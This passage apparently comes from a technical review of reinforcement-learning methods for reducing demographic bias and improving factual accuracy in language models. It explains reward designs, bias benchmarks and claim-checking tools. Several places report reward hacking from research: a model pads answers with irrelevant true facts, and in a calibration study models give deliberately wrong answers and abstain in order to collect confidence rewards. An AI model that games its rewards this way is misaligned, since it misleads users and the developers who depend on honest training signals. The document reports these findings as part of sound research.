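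Wikipedia's share is a questionable standard, since it reflects whom editors chose to write about as well as who did notable things. A third possible standard is the share of women in each profession, which would require a separate target for each profession and period. Like any standard based on actual proportions, it would also carry past discrimination into the model's output.

The right choice of $\bar\mu$ probably depends on what the text is for. A hospital that generates artificial patient records to test its software would want them to match its real patients, even if nine in ten people with some disease are women. A children's author who asks for a story about a nurse has no population to match, and an even split between men and women seems a reasonable default. A training algorithm can't make this choice, because it takes $\bar\mu$ as an input.

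The sampling method also affects the result. The 7.4% figure comes from top-p sampling, which at each step considers only the most likely words that together make up 90% of the probability. If the model gives "he" a probability of 92%, it will never write "she" at that point. Some of the original gap between the model and Wikipedia may have come from the sampling, in which case a developer could narrow it without any training.

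### Rewarding outputs for the balance of a group

Developers now often train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The group also shows how balanced the model's outputs are, which is what a distributional target concerns. But Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) explain in *Sample What You Say* that if the whole group receives a single score, no response is above the average and the model learns nothing.

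Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, solve this by scoring each response according to how common its category is in the group. In the simplest version, a response in category $z$ receives

$$R(z) = P^*(z) - \hat P(z),$$

where $P^*(z)$ is the share the developer wants and $\hat P(z)$ is the share in the group. Suppose 15 of 16 stories about nurses have a female nurse and the target is an even split. Each of those stories scores $0.50 - 0.94 = -0.44$, and the one with a male nurse scores $+0.44$. Once the group is balanced, every story scores zero. The same story can therefore earn a positive score early in training and a negative one later, which no fixed reward of the form $r(x,y)$ allows.

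The method can't reinforce a category that is missing from the group. If a model makes the nurse a man 5% of the time, about 44% of groups of 16 will contain no male nurse. Kulkarni and colleagues had a severe form of this problem. They wanted a model to solve mathematics problems in five languages, but it answered almost entirely in English, so they first had to give it supervised training in all five.

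The paper mentions demographic attributes as a use for the method but tests it on simple answer choices, natural languages and programming languages, which a program can easily recognise. A nurse's gender is only slightly harder to recognise, but a developer who wanted to balance how competent men and women seem would need a classifier for competence, which would have its own errors and biases.

Their experiments also suggest that ordinary rewards can create an imbalance. After supervised training, the model used the five languages about equally often. Training it only for correct answers then concentrated its solutions in Chinese on one set of mathematics problems and in Spanish on another. Rewards could plausibly also skew the gender a model assigns to nurses, even if they don't target gender.

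### Training on matched pairs

A target share works when the model decides who a text is about. When a user has already said who they are, the concern is usually whether someone else would have received an equally good answer. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trains on pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention. For example, one prompt might ask for cooking instructions for a Black user and the other for a white user.

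The researchers started with 2,582 pairs of prompts and had a language model label each pair using a policy they had developed with domain experts. According to its labels, 1,737 pairs should get the same response in both versions, and 379 should get different ones, such as a request for notable female or male filmmakers. Either approach was acceptable for the other 466, which included requests for advice before a blind date.

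The obvious reward would penalise any difference between the average scores of the two sets of responses. But a reward model's scores have no natural zero, so they aren't comparable across prompts. Demir and colleagues therefore compare both sets under the same prompt. Let $y$ be a response to the woman's prompt $x$, and $y'$ a response to the man's prompt $x'$. A fixed set of rules, $\tau$, swaps words such as "he" and "she" or "black" and "white", while leaving phrases such as "Black Friday" alone. The loss is

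$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\Big)^2 + \tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\Big)^2.$$

Suppose responses written for women average 6.0 under the woman's prompt, while responses written for men, after the rules reword them, average 6.5 under the same prompt. The model is then giving men better answers, and the first term is $\tfrac12(0.5)^2 = 0.125$. Training can shrink this term by improving the answers for women or by worsening those for men. The researchers also keep the ordinary helpfulness reward, which works against worsening the answers for men.

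They compared this with plain GRPO and three simpler objectives, using a model with 4 billion parameters. To start from as little bias as possible, they first fine-tuned the model on 10,000 prompts that didn't mention people. Plain GRPO made the answers more helpful but increased the differences between groups. Language-model judges gave it lower marks than the other methods on substance, tone, assumed ability and unrequested remarks about the user's group. The new objective got the highest marks with little loss of helpfulness. But it only slowed the growth of bias, and every method left the model more biased than it had been before reinforcement learning.

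The reward model was part of the cause. It scored the same response about 0.24 points higher when the prompt described a white or male person. GRPO cancels that preference because it compares responses only within a prompt. But responses also scored slightly higher when paired with the prompt that had produced them (by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender), so training encouraged the language model to tailor its answers to the group.

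A loss based on average scores can't detect every bias. If the model steered women towards nursing and men towards medicine, and the reward model scored both answers equally highly, the averages would match and the loss would be zero. The judges provide a partial check, but their ratings were noisy. All three gave the same mark on about 80% of the ratings for pairs that called for equal treatment, but most marks were near the top of the scale, and agreement beyond chance was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect.

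### Explicit and implicit tests

In an explicit test of bias, such as Li and colleagues', researchers ask a model whether it endorses a stereotype. In an implicit test, they give the model a task in which a stereotype might show without anyone mentioning it. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that alignment improved a model's results on explicit tests but worsened them on implicit ones.

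The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts based on psychological tests of racial stereotypes. In the implicit prompts, the model had to match the words "black" and "white" with pairs such as "wallet" and "revolver". In the explicit prompts, it had to state how far it agreed that black is related to revolver and white to wallet. The researchers kept the length, wording and content of the two versions as similar as possible. Other prompts used words for guilt and innocence or for pleasant and unpleasant things.

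An unbiased model should agree with almost none of the explicit statements. On the implicit prompts, it should choose at random, pairing "black" with the negative word half the time. Sun and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B before and after alignment. The explicit score fell from 49.6% to 8.1%, but the implicit score rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

A model without alignment training is also worse at following instructions. If it answered a third of the implicit prompts at random, those answers would pull its score toward 50%. Part of the rise could therefore come from the aligned model following the instructions more reliably.

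The larger uncertainty is whether the test measures attitudes to race. "Black" and "white" are also colours, and English has many phrases in which black is bad, such as "black mark" and "blacklist". When Sun and colleagues added a prefix to show that the words meant colours, the aligned model scored 93.6%, almost the same as without it. When they replaced the words with names that suggest a person's race, such as DeShawn and Jake, the score fell to 38.5%, which means the model gave the negative word to the white person more often than to the Black one.

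Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. This standard is defensible for text that people will read. But the results with names are hard to reconcile with a simple claim that alignment made the model more prejudiced against Black people.

### Making a model represent race

Sun and colleagues' explanation is that the aligned model treats "black" and "white" as colours whenever the context allows it, so whatever it learned about avoiding racial stereotypes doesn't come into play. They tested this in the smaller Llama 3 8B with activation patching, which copies a model's internal numbers from one prompt into another. They took the numbers for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts and inserted them into a question that asks whether a masked word refers to race or colour. The score is

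$$r_{\text{blind}} = \Delta P(\text{color}) - \Delta P(\text{race}),$$

where each $\Delta P$ is the change that the inserted numbers make to the probability of that answer, averaged over the model's layers. A positive score means that the model represents the word more as a colour.

| Words in the implicit prompt | Score before alignment | Score after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white | −0.022 | 0.188 |
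| Black and white, marked as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names that suggest race | −0.038 | −0.345 |

Before alignment, the model represented the names, the ambiguous words and the words marked as colours very slightly more as race than as colour. Afterwards, it represented the names much more strongly as race, and the ambiguous words just as it did the words marked as colours. Alignment therefore seems to have sharpened the model's distinction between race and colour and led it to treat the ambiguous words as colours.

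If the implicit bias arises because the model does not represent race, making it do so should reduce the bias. The researchers took the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the implicit prompts. The 8B model's implicit score fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Insertions at layers 5 to 14 had a large effect, while those after layer 18 had very little. This is the main evidence that early layers matter, although each of these measurements used only 40 prompts.

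Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about black and white gets an answer about race. The implicit score fell to 42.4%. Fine-tuning only the first 20 layers gave 42.3%, and fine-tuning only the last 12 gave 58.7%. The neutral score is 50%, so these last two results are almost equally far from neutral, although Sun and colleagues describe the early layers as more effective because the score fell further.

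Fine-tuning the early layers also lowered the explicit bias score, from 61.1% to 11.5%. However, the starting score weakens the argument because it shows that the aligned 8B model, unlike the 70B model, was already explicitly biased. The researchers therefore studied the mechanism in a model that lacks half of the pattern they wanted to explain.

The remedy also conflicts with other ideas of good behaviour. After being fine-tuned to bring up race when it might be relevant, the model answered word-matching tasks with phrases such as "Considering Black and White racial perspectives". Demir and colleagues' judges take marks off for unrequested comments of this kind, because their model is meant to leave race out when it isn't relevant. A model could in principle do both, but only if it can tell when race is relevant.

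### When groups should be treated differently

Equal treatment isn't always fair or correct. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that work on fair algorithms has mostly assumed that a system should ignore race and other group differences. The military draft in the United States applies to men but not women, so a model that gives men and women the same answer about whether it applies to them is wrong. Calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one, because the first insult repeats a stereotype.

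Wang and colleagues separate descriptive questions, which depend on facts, from normative ones, which depend on values, and treat tests of association as a third category. The military draft is a descriptive case, which a developer can settle by looking up the law. The two insults are closer to a normative case like affirmative action, where people who agree on all the facts may still disagree. Wang and colleagues tested ten models on 16,000 questions and found that recognising relevant differences is a separate skill from avoiding bias, and that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at it.

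A later paper, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), disputes what the low scores mean. It proposes that models can often recognise the relevant difference but fall back on the simpler rule of treating everyone the same, because the question requires them to find the difference and decide what follows from it at once. When the researchers split the task into those two steps, ten models did significantly better across four benchmarks. If this is right, some models that fail the test already know enough about social groups and need to be discouraged from falling back on the simpler rule.

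Training on matched pairs could strengthen that shortcut, since it rewards equal treatment thousands of times. Demir and colleagues tried to prevent this by applying their new objective only to the pairs that called for the same response, and training on the others with the ordinary reward. This worked in open-ended answers, where the model still took a person's group into account when it mattered. But on multiple-choice questions that require different treatment, it got fewer right than the model trained with plain GRPO.

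The result then depends on how the developer sorts the pairs, and Demir and colleagues acknowledge that people can reasonably dispute the labels. One of their prompts comes from a Black user who wants to reach a long-term savings goal. The researchers treat it as a case for equal treatment, and most of the advice should surely be the same for anyone. But someone might think a good adviser would mention programmes for Black savers or discrimination in lending, while someone else might find that patronising, and either label trains the model towards one of these views.

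### What BBQ and similar benchmarks can still show

Many bias benchmarks consist of short items meant to isolate a stereotype, and a flawed item can make an unbiased model look biased. For example, an item might compare "The Kenyan runner won the marathon" with "The Belgian runner won the marathon". If a model assigns a higher probability to the first sentence, that may reflect a stereotype about Africans, or it may reflect accurate information about who wins marathons. The item can't distinguish between the two, and adding more items of the same kind wouldn't help.

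Unnatural wording causes a similar problem. Demir and colleagues made some of their pairs by adding a demographic group to an ordinary question, which produced "whats the role of the male change management executive?" In the sample they print, the model gives a normal job description and points out that gender doesn't matter. The judges penalise remarks like that, but a human expert might well respond the same way to such a strange question. The answer about a female executive is better evidence of bias, because the model describes her as an "inclusion champion" and claims that research shows women listen better.

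BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark from 2022, avoids some of these problems by asking each question with and without enough information to answer it. An item in this style might describe a Black man and a white man standing outside a bank and ask which of them was planning a robbery. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A second version adds a sentence that identifies which man was planning it, and he is then the correct answer. The first version tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when information is missing, while the second tests whether it uses the evidence it is given, including evidence that fits a stereotype.

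A poor result on BBQ is still informative. Llama 3 8B gave biased answers to 46.5% of the race questions that Sun and colleagues used, and fine-tuning its early layers reduced this to 26.4%. The questions with sufficient information also help expose overcorrection. When the researchers fine-tuned all the layers, the model failed to choose an answer in 16.8% of its responses, up from 0.7% before fine-tuning, and sometimes made a positive statement about race instead. A bias score alone could make such a model look better than it is, because the model avoids naming the stereotyped person whenever it fails to choose an answer.

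Good BBQ results are much less informative. A model only has to learn to answer "not enough information" whenever a question doesn't identify the culprit, which is weak evidence of how it writes a reference letter. In Demir and colleagues' experiment, plain GRPO improved the model's BBQ results in both versions of the questions but made its open-ended answers worse on every measure of equal treatment. The differences in BBQ results between the five training methods were also too small, compared with the fluctuations during training, to separate the methods. BBQ can therefore detect an obvious problem in a model, but it is a poor way to choose between models that have already learned the format.

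### From associations to decisions

The same doubt applies to word association. People worry about biased models mainly because a model might help decide who gets a loan or a job. Matching "black" with "revolver" in a test might reflect an association that influences such decisions, or one that never comes up in them. Demir and colleagues cite research suggesting that results from multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests may not carry over to free text, and a word-matching task is further from ordinary use than either.

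Sun and colleagues' results give some support to each side. Their fine-tuning lowered both the word-association score and the BBQ score, as we would expect if both reflected the same underlying bias. But fine-tuning on statements about race could have changed each score separately, and some of the improvement may come from responses that didn't answer the question. The result with names counts against a strong link, because a loan application is much more likely to contain a name than the bare word "black".

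DiscrimEval tests decisions directly by describing a person and asking a yes-or-no question, such as whether to approve a loan. Demir and colleagues used a version with 70 scenarios, each about a 30-year-old Black or white man or woman, and measured how much the odds of "yes" changed with the person's group. Plain GRPO ended with the largest gap. When the researchers mixed in prompts that called for different treatment, their new objective ended with the same gap as plain GRPO, even though the judges preferred its open-ended answers. A direct test of decisions and a test of advice can therefore give different results.

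This makes word association a risky training target for developers. It is easy to measure and has a clear neutral point at 50%, but a model could reach 50% by learning to answer word-matching tasks at random. A more convincing test of Sun and colleagues' remedy would give the model matched loan applications before and after fine-tuning, some stating the applicant's race and some only implying it through a name.

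## Factual accuracy as a training target

Developers who train against demographic bias first have to decide what an unbiased model would do. People disagree less about what factual accuracy means, but scoring it can take a lot of work. A program can compare a short answer, such as a date, with a stored one. But a long answer may make 40 claims, and no stored list covers every true claim a model might make.

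A model can also avoid false statements by making very few statements. Much of the research on factuality rewards is therefore about making a model more accurate without making it less informative.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Researchers usually score long answers for factual accuracy in a series of automatic steps. FActScore, a 2023 tool that checks biographies against Wikipedia, helped establish the method. VeriScore, a later tool, uses Google Search instead.

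1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims. "Kilimanjaro, a dormant volcano in Kenya, is Africa's highest mountain" contains three, namely that Kilimanjaro is a dormant volcano, that it is in Kenya and that it is Africa's highest mountain. VeriScore looks only for claims that someone could verify.
2. The program searches the web for each claim and collects the results as evidence.
3. A language model reads each claim alongside the evidence and decides whether the evidence supports it.
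4. The program counts the supported claims, $F$, and all claims, $T$. The ratio $F/T$ is the answer's factual precision. Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania, so the example scores 2/3.

Precision doesn't measure how much an answer tells the reader. Suppose one answer makes two claims, both true, and another makes ten, eight of them true. The short answer has a precision of 1 and the long one 0.8, so a reward based on precision would be higher for the short answer, even though the long one contains four times as many true claims. Which answer is better depends on the reader. Someone checking a drug dose would probably want the short answer, while a student looking for essay ideas might prefer the long one.

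### A reward with three parts

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward for long answers that takes more than precision into account. They first released the paper in 2025. For a response $y$ to a question $x$, the reward is

$$R(y \mid x) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}\big[y \succ y_{\text{ref}}\big],$$

and a response in the wrong format gets −1.

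The first term is precision with a small adjustment, and it discourages false claims. The second rises with the number of supported claims, which discourages the model from avoiding errors by giving a very short answer.

A model could still earn the first two reward terms by listing true facts that have nothing to do with the question. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" in an early experiment, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, offered to explain immigration law, and went on to state many correct facts about it. The third term discourages this by adding $\mu$ if a language model judge prefers the response to one that the original model wrote for the same question.

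The researchers set $\mu$ to 0.1, so winning that comparison adds as much to the reward as a ten-percentage-point rise in precision. The detail term has a smaller effect. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the number of supported claims in a long answer adds about 0.07 to the reward when $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 0.007 when $\lambda = 0.01$.

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also reverses the ranking in the earlier example. Two true claims out of two score 0.67 and eight out of ten score 0.73, so the longer answer ranks higher even without the detail term. The effect soon fades as answers get longer, since 20 out of 20 scores 0.95 and 80 out of 100 scores 0.79.

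### Results on six benchmarks

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 7,000 questions written by a larger model. They used 3,000 for supervised fine-tuning. Llama wrote ten responses to each question, reasoning before it answered, and learned to imitate the one with the highest precision. They used the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning with GRPO, which compared four responses to each question.

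As a baseline, the researchers also trained the SFT model with DPO. For each question, they paired a high-precision response with a low-precision one of similar length, so that the model wouldn't simply learn to write less.

They tested the models on six sets of prompts:

- LongFact has 250 questions about specific objects and concepts, written by GPT-4.
- FAVA contributes 141 questions that call for information from several sources.
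- AlpacaFact has 241 fact-seeking instructions from real users.
- Biography asks for the life stories of 183 people.
- FactBench-Hard has 532 prompts from chatbot users, chosen because models tend to answer them inaccurately.
- Factory-Hard consists of difficult prompts that people have checked.

The table gives averages across the six. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answer to the original model's.

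| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO: precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO: precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO: precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| GRPO: all three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
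| GRPO: all three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model rewarded for precision and detail had the best precision and made many more supported claims, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37% of the time. The answers were padded with true but less relevant statements. A developer who looked only at the factual scores would probably have picked this model.

The researchers' main model uses precision and relevance, with the weight on detail set to zero. Its precision is 23 points higher than the original model's, and it makes 23% more supported claims. Nearly a third of its claims are still unsupported, and on Biography more than half are.

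Very short answers were less of a problem than one might expect from a reward for precision alone, since training on it increased the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0. The number did fall during SFT, when the model was trained to copy its own most precise responses.

The two main models in the table differ in training signal as well as algorithm, so comparing them doesn't show that GRPO itself produces better answers than DPO. The researchers chose the DPO pairs for precision, so the fairer comparison is with GRPO trained on precision alone. GPT-4o preferred that model's answers 43.5% of the time, compared with 37.8% for DPO. Adding relevance to the reward raised GRPO's figure to 54.4%, so more of the improvement came from the reward than from the algorithm.

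The final test also used VeriScore, which makes it partly circular, although different language models extracted and checked the claims. The researchers acknowledge this risk but didn't have people check any answers. They cite an estimated cost of $4 per response, so checking 500 responses would have cost $2,000.

### When guessing pays

Short answers are easier to check, but a developer still has to decide how to score "I don't know". Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$. If a model has probability $q$ of being right, its expected reward for answering is

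$$q - c\,(1-q).$$

This is greater than zero, the reward for abstaining, when

$$q > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If the rewards for a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer are $r_+$, $r_0$ and $r_-$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's probability of being right is above the threshold $(r_0 - r_-)/(r_+ - r_-)$.

| Right | Abstain | Wrong | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
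|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |

Under the scoring in the top row, a model does best by always guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the field usually scores language models this way, and that this helps explain why they keep producing confident falsehoods, or hallucinations. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". If two models know the same things but only one admits when it is unsure, the one that guesses will get the higher score. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers in *Nature*, makes a similar argument.

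Kalai and colleagues trace factual errors to pretraining. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain in these cases, but not if it rewards guessing. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

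The mathematics shows that guessing is the best strategy on such tests. Benchmarks would cause hallucination by influencing how developers train their models, and the mathematics doesn't show how strong that influence is. The influence is plausible, since developers compete on these scores, but learned rewards may also encourage guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human annotators often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and reward models inherit that preference.

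Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model told to answer only if it is more than 75% confident would lose three points for a wrong answer. (Their paper gives this penalty as two, but its formula gives three.) OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that models can't be perfectly accurate but can avoid hallucinating, because they can always abstain.

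### Training a model to abstain

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used the scoring in the second row of the table, with 0.1 for a refusal. Their training cut the share of trivia questions that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered wrongly from 66% to 19%, and raised the share it got right from 34% to 41%. On SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions, wrong answers fell from 71% to 5% and right answers from 2.7% to 0.7%. The model's chance of being right on SimpleQA was usually below the 10% threshold, so it scored better by refusing.

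In a separate test, only half of the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model stopped refusing altogether. It had apparently learned to follow the instruction without learning to admit ignorance in general.

*TruthRL* (2025) explains why abstentions and wrong answers need different rewards. If both get −1, a GRPO group that contains only those two provides no training signal, because all its rewards are equal. TruthRL instead gives abstentions 0 and correct answers +1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct.

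A fixed penalty produces one threshold, but a doctor and a quiz player may want different ones. Kalai and colleagues propose a method that would let users set the threshold in the prompt. An earlier attempt to train this behaviour failed because the model did not adjust to the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies one reason in how standard GRPO normalises rewards, which is to subtract the group's average reward and then divide by the group's standard deviation.

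Suppose a group has four wrong answers, each with a reward of −1, and four abstentions, each with a reward of 0. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each wrong answer −1 and each abstention +1. If the reward for a wrong answer is −9 instead, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, and the results are the same. The division removes the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one. This happens in any group with only two different rewards, and most groups in training had one or two.

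He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation. The large penalties could then make training unstable, so they also scaled down all the rewards for high targets, more strongly as training went on. This scaling doesn't change the threshold, because it multiplies the rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention by the same positive number.

When the researchers then raised the accuracy target from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which Qwen3-4B abstained rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. That was still nine points below the 90% target on average, so users can't treat the target as a guarantee.

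Other methods ask a model to state its confidence and reward it for being well calibrated, which can also go wrong. Suppose the reward is $1-(s-z)^2$, where $s$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, the highest expected reward for that answer is 0.76, which the model gets by stating 60% confidence. But if it gives a deliberately wrong answer and states 0% confidence, it gets 1. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports this kind of reward hacking in experiments where an abstention counted as a wrong answer. As models became less accurate, they generally abstained more, apparently to collect the confidence reward. To prevent this, the reward for being correct has to be large enough that trying to answer correctly earns more than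 being wrong on purpose.

### Long answers that say less

Abstention is harder to handle in long answers because a model can leave out any number of facts without refusing to answer. Wang and colleagues rewarded a long answer only if every claim in it was judged by a language model to be supported, and applied small penalties for poor formatting and thin content. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of passing, an answer with five claims earns the reward 77% of the time and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time, although expected precision is 95% in both cases.

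After training, Qwen3-4B made fewer claims. Its average fell from about 23 to between 11 and 15 on LongFact, and from about 17 to between 5 and 8 on FActScore's biographies, depending on how the researchers treated the model's reasoning.

The share of biographies without an unsupported claim rose from 5% to 44%. But refusals counted as correct because they contain no claims, and the trained model refused about 30% of these requests. This suggests that only about 14% of the requests led to a biography without unsupported claims, which is still an improvement on 5%.

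The researchers tried two other ways to encourage detail. When they rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, length changed little. Rewarding the number of claims relative to the original answer made the model write more, but led to the lowest accuracy of the methods compared. A developer who wants more detail without more mistakes therefore needs to specify which details matter.

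### Starting from what the model already knows

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, want a model to express more of what it learned in pretraining without going beyond it. Before reinforcement learning, they have the pretrained model answer each question eight times, and they check its claims against Wikipedia. They remove duplicates and unimportant claims from the supported ones and use the rest as a checklist for that question. They also use the supported and refuted claims to train a small model to predict whether a new claim is true.

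During reinforcement learning, the policy receives rewards for covering the checklist, for not contradicting it, and for making claims that the small model rates as true. It also receives rewards for general quality and format, and a penalty for excessive length.

For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the share of supported claims on FActScore rose from 47% to 61%. On LongFact, precision rose slightly, from 0.685 to 0.704. Recall, which measures how much relevant information the answer covers, rose more, from 0.614 to 0.776.

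Training with only the small model's truth score raised precision on a set of Wikipedia questions from 0.435 to 0.724 but lowered recall from 0.661 to 0.369. Training with only the checklist rewards kept recall high but lowered precision slightly, because the trained model's longer answers also contained mistakes.

The method can't teach a model anything new. If an important fact appears in none of the pretrained model's eight answers, it won't be on the checklist. The Wikipedia check keeps most of the model's false claims off the list, but the small model can still misjudge a new claim. Li and colleagues accept this trade-off because they want the model to report honestly what it has learned.

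### Rubrics of required content

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, use other models to define what a good answer should contain. For each question, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each list the points that a useful answer should cover, and a third model merges the lists. Some points are required and others optional. A rubric for "Who is Leon Wildes?" might require that he was an immigration lawyer and that he represented John Lennon, in which case adding twenty true facts about immigration law would earn nothing extra.

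The required points count for 80% of the coverage score. An answer that covers three of four required points scores 0.6, and optional points add nothing until all the required ones are there. The researchers' preferred reward is

$$R = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,R_{\text{rel}},$$

where $G$ is 1 if every factual sentence is supported and 0 otherwise, $C$ is the coverage score, and $R_{\text{rel}}$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. An unsupported sentence costs an answer half a point, but the answer keeps its credit for coverage.

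These are the results for Qwen3-4B. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's creative writing to a fixed baseline. None of the rewards were designed for creative writing.

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage | Factual sentences per answer | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 10.8% |
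| Support, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Support, rubric and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 29.2% |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of answers with no unsupported sentence but reduced coverage. It also halved the model's success at creative writing, where avoiding unsupported claims matters little. Rewarding the rubric alone had the opposite effects. The combined reward improved every measure over the original model. In a second model, it was the only tested reward that improved both support and performance on unrelated tasks.

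The third row adapts Chen and colleagues' reward, but it isn't a fair test of their method. It replaces precision with the all-or-nothing score and gives detail a weight of 0.1. Chen and colleagues saw padding return at that weight, and they gave detail no weight in their main model.

A rubric can also contain mistakes. For questions without a source document, the language models write the required points without citing evidence. If one of those points is false, the coverage score rewards the policy for repeating it.

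### Named entities and relations

A much cheaper check looks only at names. In the inverse reinforcement learning experiment, the Imperial College group suggested named-entity consistency as a feature for factuality. A program finds the people, organisations, places and dates in an output $o$ and in a source $s$, and calculates the share of the output's entities that also occur in the source:

$$N(o,s) = \frac{|E(o) \cap E(s)|}{|E(o)|}.$$

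If a news report mentions two companies and a summary mentions a third, the score falls. This helps catch invented names without a web search or a large language model.

A score based only on matching entities can't detect errors in what those entities did or to whom. If the source text is "A sued B", the summaries "B sued A", "A bought B" and "A did not sue B" all get a perfect score because they contain the same entities.

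The check can also reject accurate text. If the source has "United Nations" and the summary has "UN", a simple program counts the abbreviation as a new entity. A policy trained on this score could also do well by copying names from the source into arbitrary sentences.

Testing whether the source implies a whole sentence avoids the main problem, because "A sued B" does not imply "B sued A". *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) applies such a test to each sentence of a model's reasoning. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence implies it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. Training can then encourage correct steps and discourage false ones, whether or not the final answer is right.

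Li and Ng found that models trained to reason step by step hallucinated more on three benchmarks than comparable models without such training. Chen and colleagues found that precision was 10 points lower for DeepSeek-R1 and 13 points lower for QwQ-32B, both reasoning models, than for their non-reasoning counterparts. One explanation is that developers had rewarded these models mainly for correct answers in mathematics and programming, and not for accurate statements in the reasoning steps.

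Checking the reasoning doesn't always help, though. Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that it improved results on questions with a source document but worsened them on LongFact. They suspect the checker counted tentative ideas, which the model later corrected, as false claims.

### What claim checkers get wrong

A checker can only search the evidence it has, so the claims it labels "unsupported" include both false claims and true ones that the search didn't find. A reward that treats them alike discourages a model from writing about obscure people and recent events. When Wang and colleagues prepared their rubrics in 2026, they found that shortening Wikipedia articles often removed important biographical facts, so they used the full text. For LongFact, they knew the stored references were incomplete, so they let the judge fall back on its own knowledge. This avoids penalising some true claims,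 but errors in the judge's knowledge can then affect the scores.

The score also depends on how claims are extracted. "Einstein was born in Ulm in 1879" can count as one claim or two. A policy can also raise its precision by adding easy claims. If eight of an answer's ten claims are true, adding ten true ones as simple as "Paris is a city" raises precision from 80% to 90% without correcting the two false claims.

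Language models used as judges can disagree widely about the same text. In Wang and colleagues' rubric experiment, two judges scored the untrained Qwen3-4B on how well its biographies, written from a source, covered the required content. One gave it 0.82 and the other 0.36. After training with the combined reward, the scores were 0.92 and 0.83, an improvement of 9 points according to the first judge and 47 according to the second. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* warns that such judges also tend to favour longer responses and often miss subtle errors in fluent text.

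The verdict on some claims depends on when they are checked or which sources are used. A statement about who leads a country can be true when a developer builds a checklist and false a month later. Li and colleagues checked their claims against a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia, so training on the same lists today would reward some outdated answers. For a disputed claim, such as the number of deaths in an ongoing war, the verdict may depend on which sources the search returns first. A reward model can also acquire a political lean even when it is trained only on truthfulness.

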